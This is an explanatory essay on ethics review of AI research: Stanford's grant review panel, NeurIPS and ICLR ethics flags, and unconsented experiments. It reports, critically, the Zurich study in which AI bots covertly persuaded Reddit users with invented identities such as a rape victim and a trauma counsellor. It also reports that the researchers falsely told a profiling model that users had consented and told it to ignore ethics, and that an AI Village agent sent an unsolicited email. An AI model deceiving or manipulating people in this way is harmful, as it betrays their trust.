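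The panel settled for less from a team developing a sensor to detect stress at work. The researchers knew that an oppressive employer could use it to monitor staff, but in their first statement they promised only to take privacy seriously. After meeting with a panel chair, they explained how they would protect the data, though they still had no plan for what might happen once somebody sold the technology. The panel accepted a promise to describe the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. Other engineers may copy those features, but the promise doesn't prevent an employer from using the technology without them.

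### What the Stanford review has achieved

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 grant proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked all six of the large-grant teams and ten of the seed teams to respond to its comments. It supported every project, although at least one panel member had wanted to veto several. For 26 of the 35 seed projects, the panel raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. It was worse at suggesting solutions, and Bernstein and colleagues counted only six cases in which panel members offered specific remedies.

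After the review, the lead researchers of 23 seed projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through it again, though 37% of those whose projects had passed without a further exchange would do so only if required. Of all the researchers surveyed, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. Because so few researchers answered, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is wide, from 37% to 77%.

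Interviews with 16 researchers suggested a more modest effect, since only four could name a specific part of their research that they had changed. One of them, who was studying well-being in buildings, was considering making privacy the main research question. Another had already collected the data and could no longer act on the panel's advice. Writing the statement itself seems to have helped, since one engineer said that the team spent two hours thinking up bad uses of its technology to avoid embarrassment in front of the panel. A medical researcher complained that the panel identified problems without helping to decide whether the benefits outweighed them.

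These results show that researchers found the review tolerable and often useful, but they are weak evidence that it prevents harm. The survey relied on researchers' own accounts and had no comparison group. A few participants had applied to the programme partly because it included an ethics review. The people who created the process also wrote the evaluation, although outsiders conducted the interviews.

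Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the panel had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, which accounted for more than $67 million in funding. Bias came up in 80% of the projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. These figures measure activity and don't show whether the teams kept their promises.

One case from this period does suggest that the panel can change how researchers approach a danger. A team wanted to predict which new chemicals are toxic, and realised from the examples in the ESR's instructions that its tool could also help someone design a poison. The researchers proposed to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought this was too little for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The team then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded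 that the existing guidance was inadequate, and asked the panel for more help. As a result, the panel began work on a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

The review is still in use. For its *2026 Seed Grants*, Stanford HAI offered about 25 awards of up to $75,000, still required the one-page statement, and listed the panel's recommendation among its published selection criteria.

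### Academic freedom and cost

A panel that can hold up funding can also discourage unpopular questions. Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers can still look for funding elsewhere. That is a good answer for one institute's grants, but it gets weaker as other funders adopt the practice, which the Stanford group wants them to do. The group acknowledges this problem but does not solve it.

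Eleven of the 16 interviewed researchers who went through the process agreed, to varying degrees, that the panel should have the power to reject an especially problematic proposal, although five of them wanted it to work with the team first. Engineers were the most hesitant. One feared that a grant score would become a mixture of scientific merit and social good. Another would stop research that was demonstrably hurting people, but not research that only raised a concern about what it could become. A medical researcher asked why the panel should have this power when it would face no consequences for approving a harmful project.

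Critics of existing ethics committees fear that any review body will expand. Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is the Thing*, argue that US committees now harm science far more than they protect participants. In 2006 Morris wanted to be a subject in his own brain-scanning study while his students watched. The committee asked how he would obtain consent from himself, and gave its approval only after the semester had ended.

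The paper relies on selected cases, including some of the authors' own experiences, and the scientists it admires from history experimented on themselves and came to no harm. These cases are a poor sample for judging risk. But anyone proposing another layer of review should answer the complaint about delay, especially in a field that moves as fast as AI. Stanford's answer is reasonable so far, since its process takes a page of writing and a week or two of discussion and has no federal rules to follow.

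The people who run the ESR share some of these worries. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Beyond the IRB*, oppose giving ethics committees responsibility for harms to social groups, partly because committee members get too little training. They prefer to have colleagues coach researchers, who remain responsible for their own work. But they concede that coaching could turn into a perfunctory checklist as it grows. An engineer in the first-year interviews thought this had already begun, and called the last round of replies "busy work".

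Some defenders of outside scrutiny argue that it can also improve the science. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, point to the AIDS activists of the 1980s, who objected to clinical trials on uniform groups of patients. In response, scientists developed a second valid way to design trials, one closer to ordinary clinical practice. The example shows that social pressure doesn't always restrict inquiry, but it doesn't show that a faculty panel will usually improve research.

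Faculty time is the more practical obstacle. Two professors have to read every proposal, and some need several rounds of review. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that staff or junior researchers could filter out about half the proposals before they reach the faculty, because many carry little risk.

The European Union has used a similar filter on a much larger scale. In its Horizon 2020 research programme, every proposal considered for funding went through ethics review, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Applicants completed a checklist, two or more independent experts screened the proposals that needed it, and only serious or complex cases received a full assessment. In complex cases, the European Research Council also writes the promised precautions into the grant contract, as Waeiss and colleagues report. Because the precautions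 are in the contract, the funder can enforce them.

US funders could use their existing proposal forms to ask about possible harms. The National Science Foundation makes "broader impacts" one of its two criteria for judging proposals. But *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* points out that funders' criteria are mostly about public benefit. Applicants therefore have little incentive to volunteer a possible harm. The Stanford group recommends asking about harms in the same part of the proposal and adding one or two suitable reviewers to existing panels, which would probably take less time than setting up a separate process.

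### The argument that someone else will do it

Researchers who face objections at this stage often reply that someone else will do the work anyway. If another laboratory will publish the same result next month, the team would lose a paper by stopping the project and would protect nobody.

A Stanford team made a version of this argument about AI for remote sensing, which extracts information from images taken at a distance, such as by satellite. The team built its models for sustainability work but acknowledged that authoritarian states could use them for surveillance. It considered the extra risk small because such states could already collect the data to train their own models. The panel replied that this assumed the states would find other data and models more attractive than the team's. It suggested that the researchers find out how people in each area are already surveilled and how the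 new models would change that. The panel was right to raise this question, but it cleared the project without requiring an answer.

An engineer interviewed by Bernstein and colleagues argued that if dangerous research is inevitable, investigating it is more important than trying to prevent it. This is a good reason to study a danger, but a weaker one for building the most capable version of a dangerous tool or giving it away.

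The strength of the argument depends on who else would do the work, and when. If several companies already sell agents that find security holes as well as the university group's does, another will change little. If the nearest competitor is two years behind, publishing the agent now gives defenders two years less to prepare. A competitor's version may also be expensive or secret, whereas a free, well-documented agent would reach people who could never have built one. A small criminal gang might find it very useful, though a national intelligence service has little need of it.

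The argument also applies to the project's benefits. If another group would soon build the same agent, software maintainers would soon get its help anyway, so a team that dismisses the harm as inevitable can't fairly take full credit for the benefits.

As with calls to slow down, one team's restraint may achieve little if others carry on. Funders and conferences can do more because they can ask many teams to take the same precautions. But they can't bind a company that doesn't need their money or approval.

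Even when the argument is sound, it applies only to whether to do the work, not how. Under the ESR's instructions, applicants must imagine that someone else builds on their research, or that a company outside their control replicates it. A precaution that others are likely to copy, such as a standard test for bias, is therefore worth more than one that works only in the original laboratory.

### From impact statements to ethics flags

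Most AI projects never go through a review like Stanford's, so a conference may be the first place where an outsider asks about their effects on society. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2021 the conference introduced ethics guidelines, conditionally accepted several papers and rejected one on ethical grounds. NeurIPS later dropped the compulsory statement and moved the subject into its checklist.

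Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, want NeurIPS to reconsider its long checklist because they think it encourages authors to treat ethics as bureaucracy. Their own evidence shows that useful statements are hard to get whether they are optional or required. ISMIR, a conference on music and computing, offered authors an extra page for ethics in 2024. Only 37 of 133 papers used it, and six of those discussed only ethics committee approval. NIME, a conference on new musical instruments, requires a statement, and 49 of the 50 AI-related papers from 2024 and 2025 had one, but most covered only funding, consent and similar matters.

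Requiring a statement does get authors to write one. The statements at NIME contain little, partly because the organisers' instructions mention funding and conflicts of interest but not harm to society. Stanford's panel got better answers by asking researchers to name a risk and a design decision that addressed it, and by having people read the replies.

Reviewers can use an ethics flag to ask for a closer examination of a paper's ethics. In 2023 they flagged 3.77% of NeurIPS submissions, according to figures that Kou and colleagues cite. Kou and colleagues consider impact statements and checklists inadequate and loosely enforced. NeurIPS requires the checklist, but a paper can usually pass with unfavourable answers.

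### How NeurIPS reviewed ethics in 2026

For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS no longer required a separate section on possible harms, and authors could discuss them anywhere in the paper. It told reviewers that answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that authors should benefit from being candid about a paper's limitations and possible harms.

Any ordinary reviewer could flag a suspected breach of the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, and so could an area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a group of papers. The code is broad enough that a reviewer could flag a team for paying its data labellers less than the local minimum wage, or for training a model on a data set that its creators had withdrawn.

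NeurIPS sent flagged papers to ethics reviewers it had recruited through an open call, each of whom agreed to review up to five papers. The main ethics review ran from 6 to 20 July, with an emergency period until 13 August. The reviewers described the risks and recommended changes. Authors read the comments, without the reviewers' names, and could reply. They couldn't submit a new version of the paper at that stage, so they could only promise to act on criticisms they accepted.

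Ethics reviewers could not reject papers, but the ordinary reviewers and the area chair took their comments into account when judging a paper. In extreme cases the programme chairs, who run the selection of papers, could reject a submission on ethical grounds however good the science was. NeurIPS has a few strict limits, such as a ban on research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

NeurIPS says that the ethics review "is not a disciplinary or punitive process", and it separately handles formal penalties for breaking its rules. The organisers do not publicly label flagged papers, and authors can decide whether to publish the ethics review of an accepted paper. When the conference has rejected papers for gross violations, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

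This approach makes sense because authors would stop admitting dangers if doing so made rejection more likely. But because the process is gentle and confidential, authors whose paper is rejected for other reasons can submit it elsewhere without telling anyone that a concern is still open.

### What authors changed after a flag

Nishi and colleagues investigated how often this happens. They used ICLR because it is the only one of the three largest machine learning conferences that publishes all its submissions and reviews. Their collection contained 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 of the submissions. The number flagged each year rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags in the data, to 1,100 in 2026.

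Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected by the conference or withdrawn by their authors. The team searched a public research index for later versions of these papers, using titles, authors' names and key terms. It read the 601 best matches alongside the originals and confirmed that 446 were resubmissions. Four researchers then compared each flagged concern with the relevant parts of both versions.

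| What changed in relation to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as claims or the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent, data access or release | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or evaluations | 5 | 1% |

In 76 cases (17%), authors changed the research itself. Some obtained approval from an ethics committee or removed information that identified people. Others added safety evaluations or checks for data leakage. In the other 370 cases (83%), they changed only the wording or nothing at all.

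To find out why, the team read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often replied to ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions, some of which were missing from the next version. Nishi and colleagues think this happens because reviewers can raise a paper's score during the discussion but have no influence after a rejection. In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. Such a concern isn't necessarily the reason a paper is rejected. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6, higher than the 4 or 5 it got from the others.

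Nishi and colleagues also invited these papers' authors to an interview, and three agreed. One said the new version was much the same apart from extra tables and metrics, and that reviews serve "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared reviewing to a coin flip.

The remaining interviewee agreed that several of the criticisms were fair but thought the main one was about presentation. This author's team had nonetheless cut the material the reviewers focused on and recruited 5,000 people for another round of labelling. That is more work than a change in presentation would usually need, which suggests that the line between changing a paper and changing the research is less clear than the five categories imply.

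The 17% figure may overstate the success rate of ethics flags, because the study did not measure how often authors make similar changes without a flag. Researchers often improve rejected papers, and some of the 76 teams would probably have added a safety evaluation anyway. In six of the 25 review histories, the relevant practice existed before the flag.

The figure could also be too low. The 446 resubmissions are only 24% of the unsuccessful flagged papers, and the study can't count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Projects that changed radically would be harder to recognise, since the search ranked candidates partly by how closely their titles and abstracts matched the originals. The study also excludes the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, whose authors may have made changes while reviewers still had some influence.

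An author may also be right to leave a paper unchanged, because reviewers sometimes flag a method by mistake. If the problem was an exaggerated claim, rewording it may be the right fix. The study covers one conference, and three interviews can suggest explanations but can't show how common they are. Even so, authors made no visible change in response to nearly half of the flagged concerns, which makes it hard to argue that a flag reliably redirects research.

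### Three proposals for making flags count

Nishi and colleagues' main proposal is that a paper's ethics flags should carry over to the next conference it is submitted to. Authors would confidentially disclose the category of an earlier flag and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then look at the issue again. The ordinary reviewers would learn nothing about the earlier review, and the new conference would not have to accept the earlier verdict.

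This would deal directly with the leverage problem. It is also compatible with NeurIPS's current rules, which tell reviewers not to look for a paper's previous reviews because doing so could reveal who wrote it. But it would depend on honest disclosure, which a conference could check against ICLR's public reviews but not against confidential flags from elsewhere. It could also be unfair, because a flag often comes from one reviewer, and a mistaken one could count against a paper at later conferences. Conferences could reduce that risk by carrying over only concerns that an ethics reviewer had confirmed.

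The second proposal is to require authors to submit their plans for an ethics check before they can submit a full paper, while they can still change the data collection and experiments. Stanford's experience supports reviewing plans this early, but it is much less clear that conferences could do it. The Stanford panel handled 41 proposals in its first year, whereas ICLR reviewers flagged 1,100 papers in 2026, and an early check would have to cover unflagged projects too. Many researchers also choose a conference only when their results are nearly ready. Funders and university departments seem better placed to review plans, and could perhaps issue a standard statement that conferences agree to accept later.

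Barnett and colleagues suggest a smaller step: requiring authors to submit the ethics statement when they register their abstract, a week before the paper is due. That might make the statement more thoughtful, but it would come too late to change the experiment.

The third proposal is to match reviewers more closely to a paper's field. Two of the three interviewees discounted criticism that they thought missed the point, so better-informed reviewers might be more persuasive. The evidence for this is thin, and people in the same field may overlook the same problems. Stanford's pairing of an insider with an outsider looks like a better model. When its panel asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities, the researchers explained that living near the ice does not always mean a greater rise in sea level, and the panel accepted the explanation.

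### What authors, reviewers and chairs can do now

Authors can follow most of the Stanford process even if no funder requires it. The group with the security agent could write a one-page statement before training begins and show it to two people, such as a security researcher and someone who maintains widely used software. For each risk, the group should name the design decision that reduces it, and check before publication whether it kept to that decision. If a conference flags and rejects the paper, the group should keep a list of what it promised in its reply. In the next version, it can explain how it dealt with the concern without naming the earlier conference, since naming it would compromise anonymous review.

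Reviewers can make their concerns harder to resolve by rewording the paper if they request specific actions. When a reviewer writes only "This agent could be misused," the authors may just add a sentence to the limitations section. The area chair can check compliance if the reviewer asks them to test the agent only on isolated copies of software and to show that maintainers received the findings before publication. A reviewer who alone raises a concern shouldn't assume the others disagree, because the others may have looked only at the technical work. Treating candid authors well, as NeurIPS asks, also helps.

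Programme chairs have the most power to change the system. They can accept a paper on condition that its authors make a specific change, as NeurIPS did in 2021, and have someone check the final version. They can add a confidential question about earlier flags to the submission form. They could also make the comparison missing from the study of ICLR. For a random half of rejected, flagged papers, chairs could send the researchers a short list of unresolved concerns, then see whether they changed their research more often than the rest. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its own reviewing, with approval from an ethics committee.

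## Experiments on people who have not agreed to take part

Some studies seem to work only if the people in them don't know they are taking part. An ethics committee then has to decide whether what the researchers expect to learn justifies the deception. The best-known case in AI is the University of Zurich experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The university's committee had doubts about the plan, and the researchers went ahead without following its main advice. The forum's members found out only after the experiment ended.

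### How the Zurich experiment worked

r/ChangeMyView has nearly four million members. A member posts an opinion, other people argue against it, and the member awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Deltas give researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion. The team's anonymous draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how it produced its replies:

1. A language model filtered out new posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023.
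2. The team assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions: generic, personalised, or matched to the forum's style.
3. In the personalised condition, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. The models wrote 16 candidate replies.
5. A model acting as judge chose the best one in a knockout tournament.
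6. One of the team's accounts posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) count 34 accounts. None of the accounts revealed that AI had written its comments. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content before it appeared.

Many comments included an invented life story. The CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the forum moderators' public announcement, lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. Another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent, and instructed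 it not to worry about ethics or privacy.

The draft reports these results:

| Who wrote the reply | Basis for the reply | Replies that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | The post and a guessed profile of the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | The post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, forum style | The post, with training on past winning replies | 9% | 5–14% |
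| Human members | Whatever they knew | 3% | 2–3% |

The team concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people on the forum. But the team had commented on 1,061 posts and discarded more than half because they had since been deleted, leaving 478. If people tend to delete a post after an argument that didn't persuade them, the surviving posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. The profiling, the most intrusive part of the design, made almost no measurable difference.

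The draft also reports that no member voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. But Reddit's administrators had removed about 20 of the accounts for breaking the site's terms of service before the moderators told the public about the experiment.

### Why the committee's advice did not bind

The lead researcher submitted the plan to the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that it was the only one of the application's four studies to use AI bots. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to a university spokesperson in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers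 Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The forum bans undisclosed AI content, so following the last recommendation would have meant changing the experiment or moving it elsewhere. But the committee's opinions are not legally binding, and the university holds researchers responsible for their own projects. The draft nevertheless described the study as "approved" by the committee.

According to the CMV Mod Team, the committee had reviewed a study of arguments based on people's values, but the researchers then switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting the committee. The researchers had earlier cited a provision that lets applicants submit a group of studies before settling the details of each. This provision saves time when the studies are routine, but here it meant that the committee had not examined the profiling, which several critics later found especially objectionable.

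Responsibility became harder to trace because the lead researcher began the experiment after leaving the university in September 2024. The university told Swissinfo that it was not responsible because none of its researchers or students were working on the project while it ran. Yet its committee investigated the complaint, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. Suspending a study's approval when its lead researcher leaves, until another institution takes over oversight, would prevent this confusion.

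### Disclosure and the decision not to publish

The team contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and asked to tell the members about it. The team apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify this. The moderators complained to the university, asked for a public apology, and asked the university to advise against publication.

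The committee replied that it could not prevent publication. It considered the risks minimal and the insights important, and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It also reported the warning and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with communities before experiments begin. The moderators were not satisfied and told the forum on 26 April.

Reddit banned the remaining accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, then decided not to publish, and later issued what they called a "full and deeply felt apology". One of them wrote to a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever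 Seen’* (2025).

### What the bots wrote

Sources give different figures for how much the bots posted because they count different things. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783 comments over the four months. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, those remaining in an archive that the moderators released with Reddit's permission. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 251. Some had probably disappeared before the moderators compiled the archive, since Reddit had already removed many accounts. The draft, which the team wrote while the experiment was still running, gives a lower figure of 1,061, which counts posts.

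Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the archived comments. The bot claimed an identity, such as a profession or an ethnicity, in 43% of them, and referred to the identity of a group or of the person it was answering in 46%. It appealed to personal experience, which no language model has, in about 65%, and to outside sources such as studies or laws in 75%. It disagreed with or corrected the poster in 93%, and in most of those it also conceded something.

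The analysis also counted appeals to mental shortcuts. The availability heuristic, which means treating a vivid case as evidence that something happens often, was the most common, appearing in 44% of comments. The paper's summary also highlights confirmation bias, but that ranked only fifth in the paper's counts, at 24%.

These figures are better evidence of what the bots wrote than of why it worked. The archive doesn't identify the model or condition behind each comment, so nobody can tell whether the invented experiences won more deltas. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that people on the forum appeal to authority much less often than the bots did, but they took the human figures from earlier studies, not from comments in the same threads. The labels for mental shortcuts closely matched those of two human annotators, though the team had revised the labelling instructions using the same examples.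 Even with some labelling errors, the analysis shows that invented experiences were a routine part of the experiment, well beyond the few cases that made the news.

### Whether the deception was necessary

The researchers defended their experiment by pointing to a real danger, that someone could use AI to sway an election or flood a forum with propaganda. Platforms need to know how well that would work. Most earlier studies took place in artificial settings with paid participants who knew that researchers were watching them. The team argued that a realistic test required people to be unaware, as they would be if a propagandist targeted them. It also said that r/ChangeMyView was an ethical place to do this because its members ask for arguments against their views.

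The argument about realism justifies only some of what the team did. The team had to hide the AI to study whether an undisclosed AI can persuade people, but it didn't have to invent a rape survivor or build a profile of each poster. People who ask a forum for counterarguments haven't agreed to let a machine infer their ethnicity. A propagandist might use both fake biographies and profiles, but the team could still have learned a great deal by comparing arguments without the fake biographies.

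The moderators also denied that the experiment was needed. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything. That method avoids deceiving members, though it can't show whether a poster would have awarded a delta in a live conversation. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the general finding matches the results of laboratory experiments. This makes the finding more credible, but it also weakens the argument that the field experiment was essential.

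The two sides disagree most about harm. The researchers argued that the bot had done little harm and that none of its comments advocated harmful positions. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, replied in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* that manipulating people without their consent is not "low risk", and that the members' reactions showed the harm. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab was more concerned about the forum itself, which may no longer be able to serve its purpose if members can't trust that they are arguing with people.

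In its statement *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research extends the concern to the groups the bots impersonated and to other researchers. It points out that companies have used past scandals as a reason to restrict independent research while continuing to experiment on their own users.

Nobody seems to have measured how much harm the comments did, but a related experiment suggests that even brief exposure can have an effect. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment, in which Clifford and Sullivan asked people about 18 conspiracy theories and followed them for several weeks. Belief in the theories rose by 3%, and most of the increase disappeared when the survey also offered an ordinary explanation. One of the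 Zurich bots argued that the theory of a "controlled demolition" on 9/11 had some merit, which a researcher checking comments for obvious abuse could easily let through.

### Whether anyone should use the data

The moderators wanted the results to stay unpublished partly as a deterrent, since researchers who expect to get a paper out of an experiment may be willing to anger some members. But withholding the results also keeps outsiders from checking the analysis properly. The persuasion rates still circulate in a draft that no journal has reviewed, because Retraction Watch kept a copy after the team withdrew access. Readers may remember the "three to six times" figure without knowing how many posts the team discarded.

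The case for using the bots' comments is stronger than the case for using the members' reactions. Jaidka and Ahmed studied machine-written text from an archive the moderators had made public, and argued that ignoring the episode would not reduce the risk. Researchers still need to handle the comments with some care, because a personalised reply may reveal what the profiling model inferred about its recipient. The delta rates, however, measure the reactions of members who never got a clear chance to withdraw their data.

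A community's objections can lead researchers to retract even a study of public posts. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper based on Reddit data that its authors retracted after complaints, although they had ethical approval. The lead author, Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University, apologised for the distress the work had caused.

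It seems reasonable to let others study the released comments if they explain where the comments came from and protect the people who received them. Publishing the original experiment as an ordinary result would reward the conduct that produced it.

### Software maintainers, forum users and strangers with an inbox

In a case that became a scandal in 2021, University of Minnesota researchers sent flawed patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. As Sen and colleagues recount, the patches looked harmless and were meant to expose weaknesses in how open-source projects review code. The researchers did not tell the maintainers. They had not sought ethics approval at first because they didn't think they were studying people, and the university's committee later agreed that the work was not human research. The kernel's developers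 strongly disagreed and stopped accepting contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

The maintainers lost working time and had to re-examine earlier contributions from the university. A flawed patch that got past review could also have put millions of users at risk, although the researchers said they had taken steps to prevent this. Zurich's team could at least claim that its subjects had invited arguments, but the maintainers had invited only honest contributions.

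In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained a language model called GPT-4chan on several years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. He then let bots running the model post thousands of messages there. The board's users had not agreed to talk to bots, and the people whom the posts insulted had no say either. Kilcher described it as a prank, and the board was already full of abuse. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, blocked further downloads. No university or ethics committee was involved, and most of the pressure came from other researchers, many of whom signed a public letter condemning what he had done.

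The AI Village is a public demonstration in which several AI agents, each with its own computer and email account, work together on open-ended goals. In December 2025 its operators asked the agents to perform random acts of kindness. One agent sent an unsolicited thank-you message to the programmer Rob Pike, who reacted furiously in public. The operators then told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

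One unwanted email does much less damage than a false story about rape, but the case shows how an experiment can acquire subjects its operators didn't select. The operators were studying the agents, which chose whom to email. A team can prevent this by letting an agent email only people who have agreed to it. Agents that break into systems need stronger containment.

### When a committee can waive consent

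Sen and colleagues call research of this kind a "social challenge study", by analogy with medical trials in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers. The term covers studies that deliberately expose people or communities to a risk such as deception or loss of privacy. Their decision flowchart takes a team through these questions:

1. Does the study deliberately expose anyone to a risk? If it does, the team should work through the remaining steps.
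2. Can the team ask each person for consent? If it can, it should.
3. If not, can it get consent from the group, give public notice, or ask an independent committee for a waiver?
4. Does the study involve deception or a delayed explanation? If so, could anyone identify the participants or harm them, and can they learn the truth later and opt out?
5. Are the participants vulnerable, or could the effects last? If so, the team may need to follow up with them over time or involve the platform in the review.

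At the third step, a team that treats its options as interchangeable could choose a waiver just because it expects the group to refuse. Sen and colleagues want group consent to be one layer of protection among several.

US rules let a committee waive consent if the research involves no more than minimal risk, the waiver won't harm people's rights and welfare, and the study could not practicably be done without the waiver. Where appropriate, researchers must also give people the relevant information afterwards. For studies that use identifiable private information, a 2018 revision added the condition that the research could not practicably be done without using that information in identifiable form.

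The bioethicist Samia Hurst applied similar tests to the Zurich case in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). In her view, a low-risk study exposes people only to the risks of daily life. The bot that posed as a trauma therapist probably failed this test, because people don't ordinarily discuss traumatic events with strangers. She would also have asked whether another method could answer the research question, and whether the knowledge was worth proceeding without consent.

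Hurst admitted that as a committee member she might not have foreseen what the bots would claim to be. This difficulty is common with language models, because the committee approves a plan before the model has written anything. The committee can ask for sample outputs and list what the model may not do, such as claim a personal history or give advice about trauma. Researchers should then return to the committee if they change the prompts or the personalisation.

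### Asking the community

Hurst compares forum moderators to school administrators. A researcher who wants to study pupils asks the school first, because its staff are responsible for protecting them. On a forum, the team should send the moderators its plan early enough for them to change it, explain the risks, and agree with them on how to tell members afterwards. Sen and colleagues also recommend consulting people from the groups the study is most likely to affect, who may notice problems a committee would miss.

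The moderators of r/ChangeMyView told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers, especially those who approach them beforehand. They pointed to a list of earlier studies, but they would have refused this one. A refusal is inconvenient, but asking permission means little if a team does it only when it expects agreement.

A serious objection to giving communities a veto is that a platform could use it to block research into its own misconduct, and an extremist forum would probably use it to block research into how it recruits. The objection is stronger for observation than for intervention, because researchers can often study public posts without changing anyone's experience, whereas the Zurich bots entered conversations and tried to change people's minds. A team that wants to intervene against a community's wishes should have to show an independent committee why the public interest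 outweighs the refusal.

Suppose the university group from earlier sections, which built an agent that finds security holes, wants to know whether maintainers would notice a flaw in a fix that the agent wrote. The group could ask a project's leaders to agree to a test within a certain period, without telling the individual reviewers which fix contains the flaw. The leaders would keep the flaw out of any released version. The reviewers could agree in advance to occasional tests of this kind, which would respect their choice while keeping each test a surprise. The Minnesota researchers could have done much the same.

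### Debriefing

According to Hurst, researchers should tell unknowing participants about the experiment as soon as possible. They should also explain why they withheld the information and let participants remove their data. On a forum, this means writing to each person the bots answered and posting a notice for others who read the exchange. The message should identify the comments, list the false claims in them, and name someone who can answer questions.

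The Zurich team planned to disclose the experiment but contacted the moderators only at the end. Members waited almost six more weeks while the moderators and the university dealt with the complaint. A debriefing plan agreed in advance would have avoided most of that delay. The debriefing still would not have reached everyone, since some people had deleted their posts and many readers never commented. A team should consider the people it won't be able to debrief when it decides how many to expose.

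It is occasionally better not to debrief participants. Security researchers who set up decoy computers, called honeypots, to observe attackers can't explain the study to them without ruining it. A review board can waive debriefing if the study carries minimal risk and the explanation itself would harm participants, as Sen and colleagues note, but researchers should not skip it just to avoid embarrassment.

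### What volunteers and simulations can replace

People can consent to a study without knowing everything about it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which recruited participants held live text conversations with either a person or an AI. The researchers did not tell them which. They disabled copying and pasting so that the human persuaders couldn't easily use AI text. Oxford's internet research committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute approved the work. The experiments measured much of what the Zurich team cared about, with people who had signed up for research.

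These participants still knew that they were in a study, and they couldn't leave to read something else as they would on Reddit. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the alternatives. Surveys and mock websites give researchers the most control but are the least realistic. Simulations are easy to enlarge but depend on assumptions that often can't be tested. Browser extensions can change what volunteers see on a real platform, but only for those who install them.

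Condom-Tibau and colleagues favour a newer option, platforms such as Bluesky that let outsiders build their own feeds, apps and moderation services. A team could offer volunteers an experimental feed that contains labelled AI arguments or, if they have agreed beforehand, a feed that sometimes contains unlabelled ones. The experiment would run on a live social network, and volunteers could leave by switching feeds. But their replies may be visible to people who didn't choose the feed, so the team would have to protect those people too.

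Before testing anything on an unsuspecting community, a team should explain in writing why each of these methods is not enough, as Sen and colleagues recommend. Archived discussions can help the team choose which arguments to test, and volunteers can show whether those arguments persuade. A live forum may still be the only place to learn how members react to a suspected bot when nobody has told them to look for one. That question is much narrower than the Zurich team's, and moderators might want it answered too.

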